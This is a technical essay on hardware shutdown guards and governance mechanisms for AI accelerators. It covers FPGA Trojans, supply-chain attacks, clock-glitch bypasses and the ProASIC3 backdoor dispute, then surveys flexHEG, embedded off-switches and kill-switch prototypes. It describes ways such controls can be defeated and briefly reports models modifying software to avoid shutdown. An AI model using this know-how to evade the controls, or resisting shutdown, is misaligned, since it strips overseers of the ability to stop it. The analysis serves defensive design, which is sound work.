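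In a readback check, a second chip regularly reads the guard's configuration and compares it with a reference. *GRACIDIT* describes how the maker's tools produce, along with the configuration, a mask that marks positions to leave out of the comparison. The reference has to be stored where someone who can write the configuration can't change the reference too, or an attacker will replace both, as the researchers did with Cisco's checksums. Because a malicious configuration might turn readback off, the second chip should treat a missing answer as a fault and open the relay.

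*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* points out that attackers can deliberately trigger such a response, for example to shut down a heart monitor at a critical moment. A false alarm is the safer error for the guard, but it still stops the accelerator.

Requiring several approvals protects against the theft of a single signing key. Suppose five people hold keys, any three can approve an update, and each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year. If thefts are independent, the chance that an attacker gets three or more is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key. If keys are lost independently at the same rate, the chance that the owner can't approve a repair is also about 0.12%.

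The five keyholders' independence is doubtful in practice. If they all review updates with the same software, one intruder who controls that software can show them a harmless file and have them sign a different one. Each keyholder should therefore build the configuration separately from the same source and compare the result with the others'. This works only if the tools produce identical files each time.

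Threshold signatures let several people each hold a share of one key and jointly produce an ordinary signature, which the FPGA can check without extra logic.

### Permanence and repair

Each defence that keeps attackers out also makes errors in the guard's logic harder to correct. Suppose an operator has 10,000 guards and discovers that the power check fails for certain readings. If the guards use chips that can be programmed only once, the operator has to replace every board. At $50 per board and 15 minutes of a technician's time at $60 an hour, that costs $650,000. If they use rewritable memory behind a removable link, the operator can keep the boards and pays only for the technicians' visits, which cost $150,000.

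Even the larger sum is about 0.2% of the price of 10,000 accelerators at $30,000 each. The delay is a bigger problem, because the visits take 2,500 hours, or about six weeks for ten technicians. Until the technicians finish, the operator must either stop the accelerators or run them with a faulty guard.

A signed remote update could fix all 10,000 guards in a day, but a bad one could disable them all as quickly. This common-cause failure could happen if an attacker gained control of the signing process or an honest engineer signed a bad file. An operator can limit the damage from an engineer's mistake by updating a few guards first and waiting before updating the rest, but an attacker with the key could update them all at once.

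The choice depends partly on how likely the rule is to change. The guard's logic is small enough to prove correct before installation, so it should rarely need urgent repairs. Its power limit is more likely to become outdated, perhaps when the owner installs a different accelerator. Switches inside the enclosure could set the limit, so that it could be changed by hand while the logic stayed permanent.

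The guard could also let remote messages change its working limit, but only up to a ceiling of 700 watts fixed in its permanent logic. A forged message could then lower the limit and cause needless trips, or cancel an earlier reduction, but it could not permit more than 700 watts. This would add another input, which the proofs would have to cover.

For a circuit this small, a one-time-programmable chip or a write-protected memory seems the better choice, and the visits needed to change the logic are tolerable. The case is weaker for more complex rules. If the safety logic had to recognise particular kinds of AI workload, for example, its designers would almost certainly need to revise it, and they would have to accept the risks of an update channel.

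### Radiation

Configurations also change by accident, because stray particles produced by cosmic rays occasionally flip a cell in an SRAM-based FPGA, even at ground level.

The effect depends on which cell flips. If the relay table's cell for "on time, within limit, not tripped" flips to 0, the relay opens and the accelerator stops needlessly. If the cell for "on time, within limit, already tripped" flips to 1, nothing changes until a trip, after which the relay closes again as soon as the heartbeat and power return to normal, without anyone pressing reset.

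The smallest 7-series chip has 4,310,752 configuration bits. If each million bits has 100 flips in a billion hours, one guard would have a flip about every 265 years, and 10,000 guards together would have about 38 a year. Most would hit parts of the chip that the guard doesn't use. If 3% of the bits matter, about one guard a year would develop a real fault.

The usual remedy is configuration scrubbing. The memory is divided into small sections, each with extra bits used to identify which cell has flipped. A circuit reads the sections in turn, corrects any error and writes the section back. If it reads 32 bits per edge of a 50 MHz clock, one pass over the smallest chip takes 2.7 milliseconds.

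Scrubbing repairs the circuit but not the values in its flip-flops, so a wrong value written by a faulty lookup table can remain after the repair. Designers therefore add triple redundancy, and scrubbing repairs one faulty copy before a second is likely to fail. The NRC tells its reviewers to examine both triple redundancy and error detection.

Scrubbing conflicts with security because a circuit that can repair the configuration can also change it. The guard can avoid this by detecting errors without correcting them. The checking circuit then only needs to read the configuration, and any mismatch opens the relay until somebody restarts the guard, reloading a clean copy from the protected memory. By the figures above, this would cause about 38 shutdowns a year across 10,000 machines, nearly all of them unnecessary. That is a small drawback compared with the security gained by allowing no circuit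 on the chip to rewrite the guard. In space, where flips are far more frequent, the same policy would stop the machine too often, so the designer would have to accept scrubbing or choose a chip whose configuration cells radiation cannot easily flip.

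## Can the chip, its design tools and its suppliers be trusted?

A one-time-programmable part makes the guard's logic permanent, which helps only if the logic was sound. If somebody tampered with the design, the tools or the chip beforehand, the part makes that tampering permanent too.

Engineers call a hidden malicious change to a circuit a hardware Trojan. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) describes its two parts, a trigger that starts the attack and a payload that does the harm. In the guard, the trigger might be an unusual rhythm of heartbeats, and the payload might be a gate that holds "tripped" at 0. The guard works normally and passes its tests until that rhythm arrives.

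According to Luna Innovations' *The Integrity of FPGA Designs*, a design has complete integrity only if it performs the function in a trusted description and nothing else. Ordinary tests seldom show whether a circuit does anything extra, because testers have no reason to try the one input that would reveal it.

### Purchased logic blocks

Engineers often buy ready-made logic, such as an Ethernet controller or an encryption circuit, and the seller could hide a Trojan in it. *CITADEL* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to write Trojans into hardware source code. In one example, an altered encryption circuit compiled and worked correctly in normal operation, and the Trojan was still present after synthesis.

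Automatic detectors may not help much with large designs. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) planted Trojan-like patterns in circuits of industrial size, which can have millions of connections. The machine-learning detectors they tried failed to find these patterns. Public test circuits are much smaller, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a detector will work on a commercial chip.

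These are laboratory results, and the guard can avoid the problem by using no purchased logic. Its source code would fit on a few pages, so several people could read all of it. For larger projects, the NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), a guide to FPGAs in American military systems, recommends accepting only readable source code and examining it for malicious functions. It also recommends checking the code's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the seller published, but it doesn't rule out a Trojan that the seller put there.

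### Malicious design tools

The classic example of a malicious tool is a compiler that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. As Silicon Exposed's *Threat modeling for FPGA software backdoors* (2014) explains, when the compiler compiled the login program, it added a secret password. When it compiled a clean copy of the compiler, it added the same behaviour to that copy, so nobody could find the backdoor by reading source code.

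An FPGA tool could sabotage the guard in the same way. Changing only seven configuration bits, the zeros in the relay's lookup table, would stop the guard from ever tripping.

The tool would first have to recognise the guard. Silicon Exposed points out that if the engineer's computer is online, the tool can send the design to an attacker and receive a tailored change. An offline tool has to rely on a list of known source files or on telltale patterns. For example, four registers with particular starting values almost certainly belong to the hash function MD5. The guard's timer is less distinctive, because many harmless circuits count clock edges and compare the total with a constant. Users would soon complain about a tool that sabotaged all of them.

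It therefore helps to build the guard on an offline computer, with a version of the tools that is older than the guard's design. The NSA also advises blocking automatic tool updates and checking the hash of installed software. These checks need to cover libraries as well as the main program, because in one of the attacks that *SynFuzz* (2025) considers, a genuine synthesis tool uses a corrupted library and so translates correct source code into a malicious circuit.

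Engineers can also check what the tools produced. In *Trusted Design in FPGAs*, a 2007 paper written at Xilinx, Trimberger recommends extracting a netlist from the finished design and comparing it with the original. The comparison finds added logic as well as missing logic. With a custom chip, the same check means photographing the circuit and stripping it away layer by layer, which destroys the chip.

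Researchers have since found ways around such comparisons. *Malicious LUT* (2016) presents a Trojan that matches the source code at every stage until the place-and-route tool writes the configuration file, after which it is always active. In *Malicious Routing*, Ahmed, Wiersema and Platzner report that a newer method can catch this attack by verifying the configuration file itself. Their own attack also evades that method, because the Trojan stays disconnected in the file and is connected only while the chip is being programmed.

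That last attack requires control of the programming step as well as the design tools. An owner who reads the configuration back from the finished chip with a separate computer should see the extra connection, if the chip allows readback.

Open-source tools exist for only some FPGAs, and Thompson's example shows that clean source code is not enough. The NSA also recommends reproducible builds, which let engineers compare configuration files built on separate computers. The comparison exposes tampering with one computer but not a flaw in the copy of the tools that everybody downloaded. A second, unrelated set of tools could expose that flaw. Those tools would produce a different file, so engineers would have to prove that the two circuits behave identically, which is practical for a circuit as small as the guard.

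There seems to be no confirmed public case of an FPGA design tool inserting a Trojan. Most designers are more likely to encounter the accidental removal of redundant logic, which the NRC has seen in real projects.

### Does the factory know what to attack?

A factory that makes a custom chip receives its complete layout, so if the guard were a custom chip, a factory employee could trace the wire that controls the relay and sabotage it. In *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, Perez and Pagliarini (2021) built a test chip with four encryption circuits and gave each a Trojan that leaked its key through the chip's power use. By their account, an attacker at the factory would need just over an hour for the whole attack, which worked on every sample they tested.

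An FPGA leaves the factory blank. Trimberger argued that this protects the owner, who can load the design later in a secure place. Someone at the factory doesn't know where the guard's timer will be or which pin will drive the relay, so they could only guess at a change that would affect either. The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Levels of Assurance Definitions and Applications* (2022) uses the term "blind attacks" for attacks whose outcome is hard to target or control. The agency's 2024 guide excludes design-stage alterations to a whole FPGA family from the lowest assurance level, which covers cheap attacks with predictable results.

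Designers can further reduce the chance that a factory change succeeds. Trimberger suggested putting three copies of critical logic in different parts of the chip, so that a change would have to affect two of them in the same way. An owner of many guards could also lay out each one differently. Suppose the factory has altered the same 50 of 5,000 logic blocks on every chip. If all 10,000 guards share one layout, the relay's lookup table lands on an altered block in every guard or in none, whereas with random layouts it does so in about 100 guards. Engineers would have to check the timing of every layout.

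Trimberger worked for a company that sells FPGAs, but the argument is sound for Trojans in the ordinary logic blocks. It is weaker for Trojans in the parts of the chip that every design uses. Mal-Sarkar, Karam and colleagues replied to Trimberger in *Design and Validation for FPGA Trust under Hardware Trojan Attacks* (2016), describing several Trojans that don't depend on the owner's design.

One of them is in the clock manager, a block that multiplies or divides the incoming clock. The Trojan counts clock edges to a large number, then speeds up the clock. If this raised the guard's clock from 50 to 73 MHz, the timer would never reach its threshold, as in the earlier example of a host that controls the clock. The alternating signal to the relay would continue at 73 kHz instead of 50 kHz, and the transformer would pass it. The guard takes its clock directly from a crystal, so it doesn't need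 the clock manager, but its clock still travels through wiring and buffers that the factory made. The check against a second crystal should therefore be on another chip, preferably from another maker.

Such a Trojan can stay inactive too long for testing to find it. At 50 MHz, a 52-bit counter runs for nearly three years. A count held in ordinary flip-flops is lost when the power goes off, so if staff test each new guard for ten days without a break and then switch it off and on every week in service, any counter too slow to finish during the test will never finish in service. This doesn't work against other triggers, or if the Trojan can save its count in flash memory. Each restart also stops the accelerator, unless other guards can keep it running.

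Mal-Sarkar and colleagues also describe Trojans in the output blocks, which could disable a pin or damage the chip by driving a pin that should be an input. Either would probably stop the guard's alternating signal and open the relay. To keep the relay closed, a Trojan would have to keep the right pin switching after a trip. An attacker who didn't know the design could do this with a Trojan that detected any regular signal on a pin and continued it, but this would need extra circuitry in every output block.

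### What inspection can find

Trimberger also proposed cutting open a sample of chips to look for added circuitry. Thousands of customers use the same FPGA model, so one inspection can benefit all of them. Manufacturers examine returned chips for defects and might notice tampering.

An FPGA's regular structure should make inspection easier, because an inspector can compare each logic block with its neighbour. But if the factory has altered every block in the same way, the blocks will still match, so the inspector also needs the original layout. Mal-Sarkar and colleagues add that the regular structure helps an attacker find special parts such as the clock manager. They doubt that imaging is practical, because it is slow and expensive, the metal layers hide the transistors, and removing those layers can ruin the chip.

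Inspecting a sample also leaves doubt about the other chips. If 100 chips in a batch of 10,000 contain a Trojan, destructively inspecting 300 chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only ten contain it, the chance falls to 26%. However, an altered chip would be unlikely to reach the guard's owner if the factory altered so few, unless somebody further along the supply chain sent those chips to that owner.

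Power measurements leave the chip intact. Mal-Sarkar and colleagues suggest running the clock while holding all the inputs constant, so that the ordinary logic stops switching and a hidden counter is easier to detect. The extra power could be tiny, since a binary counter of any length changes only two bits per clock edge on average. Normal variation between chips can hide a signal that small.

It is even harder to show that the configuration circuitry has not been tampered with. Trimberger expected attackers to prefer it to the logic blocks, and he recommended verifying it completely because it is a small part of the chip. Mal-Sarkar and colleagues object that a test can show that these security functions work but not that nothing leaks the key. Testing is also unlikely to reveal a hidden access code. If the circuitry accepted any file that came with a secret 128-bit number, a tester trying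 a billion numbers a second would need more than 10^21 years on average to find the number.

### The ProASIC3 dispute

Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, reported a hidden code of this kind in the ProASIC3, a commercial flash-based FPGA from Actel, which was by then part of Microsemi. Actel advertised that nobody could read the configuration back from the chip, because it had not built in a circuit for doing so.

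The researchers worked through the debug port. They learned its known commands from files that Actel's software produced, then tried other command numbers to see which ones accepted data. One undocumented command required a 128-bit key. The key was protected well enough that the researchers estimated it would take about 2,000 years to work out from the chip's power use with standard equipment. With a more sensitive method that their sponsor had patented, they recovered it in about a day.

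The key unlocked functions that could read the customer's design and rewrite protected memory. Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012) quotes a later statement by the researchers that the same key worked on every ProASIC3 and on three related product families. The circuit was part of the silicon, so no patch could remove it.

Skorobogatov and Woods called this a deliberate backdoor. They argued that the developers must have known about the hidden functions because Actel's design software contained traces of them. They distinguished the backdoor from ordinary test commands because it gave access to designs that the company had promised to protect.

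Microsemi denied this on 31 May 2012. According to Evertiq's *Microsemi refutes researcher claims* (2012), the company said there was "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security". It said the researchers had found an internal facility for factory tests and failure analysis, which was disabled in all shipped chips and could be entered only with the customer's passcode. It also said it could not confirm or deny the findings without more technical details and access to the researchers' equipment.

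The researchers answered that the passcode blocked the hidden key only if the customer programmed a special fuse, which the company did not tell customers about. They could also extract the passcode. A permanent lock was available, but they said fault injection could defeat it.

Early news coverage blamed the Chinese factory that supposedly made the chip. Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012) found no evidence for this and argued that a factory would find it very hard to add such a complex function to someone else's design, and that a debugging feature was much more likely. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov denied ever accusing China, although a letter on the same page stresses that the chip was made there. He also wrote that Microsemi had later confirmed that the hidden access was the factory test interface.

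Both descriptions seem partly right. The designers deliberately included the access, probably for testing, and it undermined a protection Actel had advertised. Nobody has shown that they meant to harm customers or that the factory added anything to the design.

The designers' motive matters little to the guard's owner, because anyone with the key and a connection to the debug port could have replaced the guard's circuit. A key extracted from one chip would have worked on all the others. The defence is again to leave the port unconnected inside a sealed enclosure. The chip had been on sale for about seven years before outsiders published the flaw, going by the dates in eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*. A long record without reported problems is therefore weak evidence that a chip has no hidden access.

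### From the factory to the finished board

Attacking later in the supply chain has one advantage over attacking at the factory, because people at that point may know which customer will get the chip and what it is for.

| Stage | What someone could change | What a check could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | Put a different chip, or a second one, in the package | X-rays show the size and number of chips inside |
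| Distribution | Sell a used, relabelled or altered chip | Authenticity tests catch many fakes, but not necessarily an altered genuine chip |
| Board assembly | Connect the debug port or fit an oscillator that can change speed | Comparison with a reference board shows extra wires and parts; a second crystal exposes a wrong frequency |
| Programming | Load a different configuration or copy a secret key | Readback on the owner's equipment shows a changed circuit but not a copied key |

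Counterfeits are the best documented of these problems, and Skorobogatov lists a US Senate hearing on fake parts in military equipment. Most counterfeiters presumably want money rather than control of the customer's machine, but their chips can still harm the guard, since a used flash-based FPGA may be close to the end of its life. There seems to be no confirmed public case of a malicious counterfeit FPGA, but the NSA counts malicious counterfeits among the threats that even its lowest assurance level must address.

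Attackers can alter a configuration at the programming stage without having the source code. Ender, Swierczynski and colleagues worked out enough of a configuration format in the laboratory to add a Trojan to somebody else's design (*Insights into the Mind of a Trojan Designer*, 2019). A contractor who programs the guards could do the same, so the owner should program them after the boards arrive. This also keeps the design from the factory and the assembler, which is the advantage of a blank chip.

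For these stages, the NSA advises buying from authorised distributors, checking that each FPGA is authentic, clearing any memory chips and protecting the FPGA during assembly. Official guidance is still growing. The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists a further report on FPGA security from January 2025 and two on custom chips from August 2026. One of the August reports sorts threats to custom chips into 18 categories, according to ExecutiveGov (2026).

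### Several suppliers and a vote

Designers can also limit what an undetected Trojan can do. *Trojan-Resilient NTT* (2026) describes a cryptographic circuit that monitors its own timing and the order of its steps. It can detect abnormal behaviour whether the problem originates in the factory, a malicious configuration or an ageing chip. Such monitoring is less convincing if the monitor is on the suspect chip.

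Mal-Sarkar and colleagues propose running two copies of a circuit and switching on a third only when the two disagree. Engineers give the synthesis tool different settings for each copy so that one Trojan is less likely to affect both. A Trojan in the circuit that compares the results could still defeat the scheme, a problem Mal-Sarkar and colleagues also noted in Trimberger's three-copy scheme. The guard can avoid this weakness by using separate chips and voting through the relay contacts.

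Suppose each supplier independently has a 2% chance of having delivered a chip that will not trip. With two guards from different suppliers, either of which can cut the power, the chance of a blocked shutdown falls to 0.04%, but one malicious supplier could shut the accelerator down at will. Three guards from different suppliers with a majority vote prevent that, and the chance of a blocked shutdown is still only 0.12%. Engineers would have two more sets of tools to learn and two more sets of security notices to follow.

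Independent chips are hard to buy because most FPGA companies outsource manufacturing. If all three brands come from one factory, with a 1% chance that somebody there can disable them all, the risk rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. The owner therefore has to ask where each company has its chips made, and to vary the design tools, oscillators and power sensors too.

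## What has been proposed and built for AI hardware?

Several groups have proposed real counterparts to the guard. These would monitor, limit or shut down AI hardware, but the groups have built only small parts of them so far.

One reason to put limits outside the host's software is that an AI system may be able to change it. In a Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) argues that software safeguards operate at the same level as the models they constrain, so a capable enough adversary can get around them. Malek (2026) writes in *The AI Kill Switch* that models have already broken rules in their instructions and modified software to avoid a shutdown. In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call behaviour that undermines human control a major challenge to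 safety testing in practice.

Many designers also treat the accelerators' owner as an adversary. A government may want proof that a rival is keeping an agreement on AI training, or want stolen chips to stop working. Such owners have physical access to the hardware, so these designs need physical defences that a company guarding its own machines could partly replace with locks and staff.

### What can a simple circuit measure?

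A small circuit can measure physical quantities, count events and compare bits. Each of these leaves something out:

| Measurement | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The accelerator is drawing more than the limit | Which computation is using the power |
| Traffic volume | How many bytes crossed a link | What the bytes mean |
| Elapsed time | A permission has expired | What the machine did in the meantime |
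| Signature | The holder of a key approved this file or request | Whether the approved job is harmful |

No such measurement shows whether an output is harmful. A program that searches a network for weak passwords has the same bits whether the network's owner or an intruder uses it. The harm depends on who uses the program and why, which the circuit cannot measure.

Power use is also a poor indicator of what kind of work a chip is doing. Ansari (2026) surveys 20 proposed mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and that no published study gives an error rate for detecting training this way. By the survey's figures, training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. If 250 accelerators shared that load at 600 watts each, none would reach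 the guard's 700-watt limit.

Combining several measurements makes AI training easier to recognise. Ansari reports that classifiers using power, network traffic and processor activity identified it with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. But nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against users who disguise their work. Even without disguise, 95% accuracy would mean about 500 mistakes in 10,000 jobs.

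Counting operations can miss fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a new purpose and typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training. Someone could therefore give a model a dangerous skill without coming near a limit set for training. Signatures aren't sufficient either. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) warns that current accelerators have no protection against attacks that combine individually authorised operations to leak data.

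### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most detailed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, required that nobody be able to bypass the check, even by expert physical tampering, without permanently disabling the chip. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) then worked out how engineers might build flexHEG.

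The design has two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small computer that monitors an accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules. It can sign a certificate that a job followed the rules, so the owner doesn't have to reveal the job. The secure enclosure protects the processor and the accelerator from tampering.

A processor that sits beside the accelerator could receive false readings. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour an interlock, a component through which all data and instructions must pass on their way into the accelerator. The interlock decrypts incoming data and holds it briefly in a buffer, where the guarantee processor can read it. The interlock also encrypts outgoing data so that only approved accelerators can use it. The guarantee processor controls the keys, so it can identify which machines are working together and cut one off. The accelerator can remain a black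 box because the design does not require anyone to trust its inner workings.

The network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the rest of the data centre, is a promising place for the interlock. Engineers can replace the controller without redesigning the accelerator, and Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary between customers.

The interlock can also count the operations behind a result when many accelerators contribute. In the proposed method, each interlock keeps a separate entry for every accelerator and, when data arrives, updates each entry to the higher of its own value and the incoming one. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. A's table then reads 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a total of 3,000. If the interlocks kept only a single running total,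 A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a table for a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes. That is small for a data centre but far more than the guard's hundred logic blocks could hold.

An owner could still hide earlier training by saving a half-trained model and loading it again as "new" data. The proposed remedy is a delay before unexplained data can be used. With a three-month delay and a limit of 10^26 operations per job, a developer restarting ten times to reach 10^27 operations would need at least 30 months.

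### The enclosure

A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for inspections. Enforcing rules on future use also requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, which disables the accelerator before an intruder reaches the logic. One detection method embeds a fine conducting mesh in the walls and measures its resistance or capacitance, which changes when a drill or probe breaks the mesh. The enclosure could then disable the accelerator with a burst of voltage from charged capacitors, one-time links that permanently alter the chip, or a small amount of material that burns at high temperature. Speakers at BSides Las Vegas (2025) reported destroying computing hardware with a detonator in a modified GPU heatsink.

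Heat and repairs make AI accelerators harder to enclose than the small security modules that banks use. One accelerator can produce 1,200 watts of heat, so air or coolant has to pass through the enclosure. Sealing a whole rack is simpler than sealing each chip, but a rack needs maintenance more often. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates from Meta's published figures that an accelerator has one unexpected hardware failure in about 50,000 hours. At that rate, a rack of 72 would have one about every 29 days. Not every failure requires opening the rack, and Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators.

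They also think states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, so these enclosures fall well short of the 2024 memo's requirement. Ansari argues for a lower standard, in which tampering costs ordinary companies more than compliance does and leaves evidence when a state attempts it. That standard seems achievable, but it suits inspections better than emergency shutdowns, where evidence of tampering would come too late.

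### FPGAs and reliable time

Petrie and Aarne suggest running some or all of the guarantee logic on FPGAs, because outsiders can audit a published configuration and because an FPGA's regular structure and changeable layout reduce the risk of hardware Trojans. Another option is to buy three guarantee processors from different makers and take a majority vote of their outputs.

Even on an FPGA, a guarantee processor would have little in common with the guard. Ideally it would have about 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator. It would also run general-purpose programs and accept updates, so the argument for a fixed circuit doesn't apply to it.

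A designer could combine the guarantee processor with a small fixed circuit. The processor would make the complicated checks and regularly renew a permission, and the circuit would cut the power whenever the permission lapsed. This would stop the accelerator if the processor crashed, but not if hostile software took over the processor and kept renewing the permission.

In the flexHEG design, an accelerator stops if it goes too long without a new licence, a signed message that authorises further use. This requires a reliable clock, for which Petrie and Aarne propose either a secure real-time clock or a counter of clock cycles. Each licence can also specify the oldest permitted version of the rules, which forces owners to install updates.

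A licence measured in clock cycles has no fixed end date. Suppose it covers 30 days of cycles at 1,410 MHz, the top frequency of Nvidia's A100. At the chip's lowest frequency, 210 MHz, the same count lasts 201 days. An owner could also leave the chip idle and save the unused cycles for later, a risk that Petrie and Aarne would reduce by requiring usage reports. A cycle counter is reasonable for limiting the amount of work, but a licence that must end on a certain date needs an independent clock with its own battery. The 2024 memo calls for such a clock to be inside the tamper protection and to resist attacks aimed at it.

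### How long would new chips take?

Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in the most advanced AI work. They allow one to four years to change all the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to stop being useful for that work. If manufacturers began in December 2026, the process would end between the middle of 2030 and late 2034. People could still use older chips for less demanding jobs after that.

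Parts added to existing machines could arrive sooner. Petrie and Aarne think two to four years is possible if the parts fit easily into current data centres, which they call the main uncertainty. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* says buyers have to approach accelerator makers while a chip's architecture is still under discussion, because hardware security features take years to develop.

### Embedded off-switches

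Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting the protection inside the accelerator, in thousands of tiny security blocks. Each block controls a small but essential piece of the chip's logic, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. A block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers up, the block's usage allowance is zero. The block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it out.
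2. An authoriser, such as a regulator, signs a licence for that number.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key wired into the circuit, then adds to its allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the logic it controls.

Each licence matches only one random number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. The design is a form of de-energise to trip, since the chip stops unless a new licence arrives. It therefore works on a stolen chip that nobody can reach with an "off" signal.

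A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. Ansari thinks the transistor budget looks tight once designers add glitch detectors and protection against attacks that read secrets from power use. That protection may matter less than the glitch detectors, because the blocks hold only public keys.

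This design's main strength is that an attacker has to disable most of its many blocks without damaging the logic beside them. If each microscopic edit succeeded 99% of the time, the chance of making 1,000 edits without a failure would be about 0.004%.

The allowance measures operations rather than time. Petrie describes no separate oscillator and suggests placing the blocks where the accelerator's signals have time to spare, which implies that the blocks run on the accelerator's own clock. Slowing that clock does not let an attacker do more total work, because a chip at half speed uses up its allowance half as fast. But it does make the licence last longer, as it would with a counter of clock cycles.

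Speeding up the clock or lowering the voltage could be more serious. For example, when an ordinary four-bit counter goes down from 8 (1000) to 7 (0111), it stores 1111, or 15, if the leftmost bit changes too late. It then counts down to 8 and jumps back to 15, so the allowance never runs out. The same kind of error stopped the guard's timer from reaching its threshold.

Petrie argues that such attacks are generally unreliable because they must disturb thousands of separate circuits, and proposes glitch detectors and random timing as defences. The argument is weaker for a shared clock, which reaches every block at once and may make identical blocks fail together. Giving the blocks much shorter signal paths than the rest of the accelerator would be a better defence, because the accelerator's own calculations would then fail first. Using several block designs on each chip, as Petrie recommends,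 would also help.

### On the accelerator or beside it?

| | Blocks inside the accelerator | Separate FPGA |
|---|---|---|
| Clock and power | Shared with the accelerator | Independent |
| Physical bypass | Thousands of microscopic edits | One wire across the relay, if the enclosure fails |
| Existing machines | Need new accelerators | Can be fitted |
| Outside inspection | Needs the maker's secret layout | Anyone can check a published design |
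| Correcting a mistake | Needs a new accelerator | Needs a new configuration or board |
| Emergency stop | Waits for the allowance to run out | Takes milliseconds |

The separate FPGA looks better for an operator who controls the building and worries about hostile software, because it can go into today's machines and the software cannot disturb its clock. A government that worries about owners with laboratories has more reason to want blocks inside the chip. The two could also work together, since neither depends on the other.

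### The designs of 2026

*Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, July 2026) proposes an FPGA that controls how AI agents act together, for example in a group of drones. The agents' reasoning stays in software, and the FPGA receives only short records, which can include the sender, topic, confidence level, time and expiry. It releases a joint action when the records satisfy fixed rules. A rule might require three drones to report ready within 200 milliseconds and an operator to approve.

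Such rules suit an FPGA well because they concern timing, counting and approval. But the records come from software, so if hostile software labels a dangerous action as routine, the FPGA will apply the rule for routine actions. The design includes a separate safety layer close to the motors, which limits thrust and can override commands whatever the records contain. That layer is the part most like the guard. Borghoff and colleagues present the whole design as a concept and report no complete prototype or measurements.

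Forzani described a shutdown circuit that sits inside a graphics processor and waits for a 64-byte message from a trusted outside monitor. The circuit checks the message with a stored secret key and a counter that prevents reuse, then disables or slows the processor if the message is genuine. In simulations with two small open designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, it accepted genuine messages and rejected repeated ones.

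Each check took about 1,376 clock cycles, which is roughly one microsecond at 1,410 MHz and 28 microseconds at the guard's 50 MHz. The circuit would occupy less than one millionth of the area of a GPU, presumably a full-sized commercial one. The logic therefore needs little time or chip area, but these figures don't establish that it would withstand an attack on a real chip, where someone might extract the key or disturb the clock. The circuit is also energise to trip, meaning that it needs a message to stop the processor, so anyone who blocks that message keeps the processor running.

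The proposal closest to the guard is a project on the funding site Manifund. Its organisers are seeking $173,000 to connect an FPGA with clockless logic between a host and Nvidia accelerators and measure how quickly it can cut an accelerator off. If the FPGA lost power, the accelerators would too. The organisers promise a response within microseconds but have yet to demonstrate it.

Cankaya and colleagues propose FPGA-based devices at the boundary of a data centre. Each device would pass traffic through, remove places where a sender could hide messages, and give an inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of the contents. The inspector could later demand the original data and check it against the fingerprint. The devices would provide evidence of what left the data centre but wouldn't shut anything down.

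### What exists today

Some of the necessary technology is already on sale. Nvidia's H100 has counters for operations, memory access and power, and protected computing that can prove which software it started. Neither can replace the guard. Ansari points out that firmware can reach the counters, which engineers designed for debugging. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the memory isolation of the newer Blackwell chips still depends on a protected area of the host's processor, and commercial suppliers exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against.

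The prototypes are partial. Petrie and Aarne mention one flexHEG prototype that takes detailed power measurements. Future of Life Institute's *Hardware Backed Compute Governance* describes a demonstration in which a model ran inside an Intel processor's protected area with an off-switch that the borrower of the model could not remove. The developers say it isn't necessarily ready for use, partly because it ran on ordinary processors, which are slow for AI. A company called TamperSec is also developing enclosures, according to a recruitment notice by jonathan h.

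| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| H100 counters and protected computing | Deployed, for other purposes |
| Power-measuring flexHEG device | Prototype of one part |
| Off-switch in an Intel protected area | Prototype |
| Destructive response in a GPU heatsink | Prototype |
| Forzani's shutdown circuit | Simulation |
| Data-centre boundary device | Concept, with a slow software simulation |
| Complete flexHEG system | Concept |
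| Embedded off-switches | Concept |
| FPGA coordination layer | Concept |
| FPGA test bench on Manifund | Concept, seeking money |

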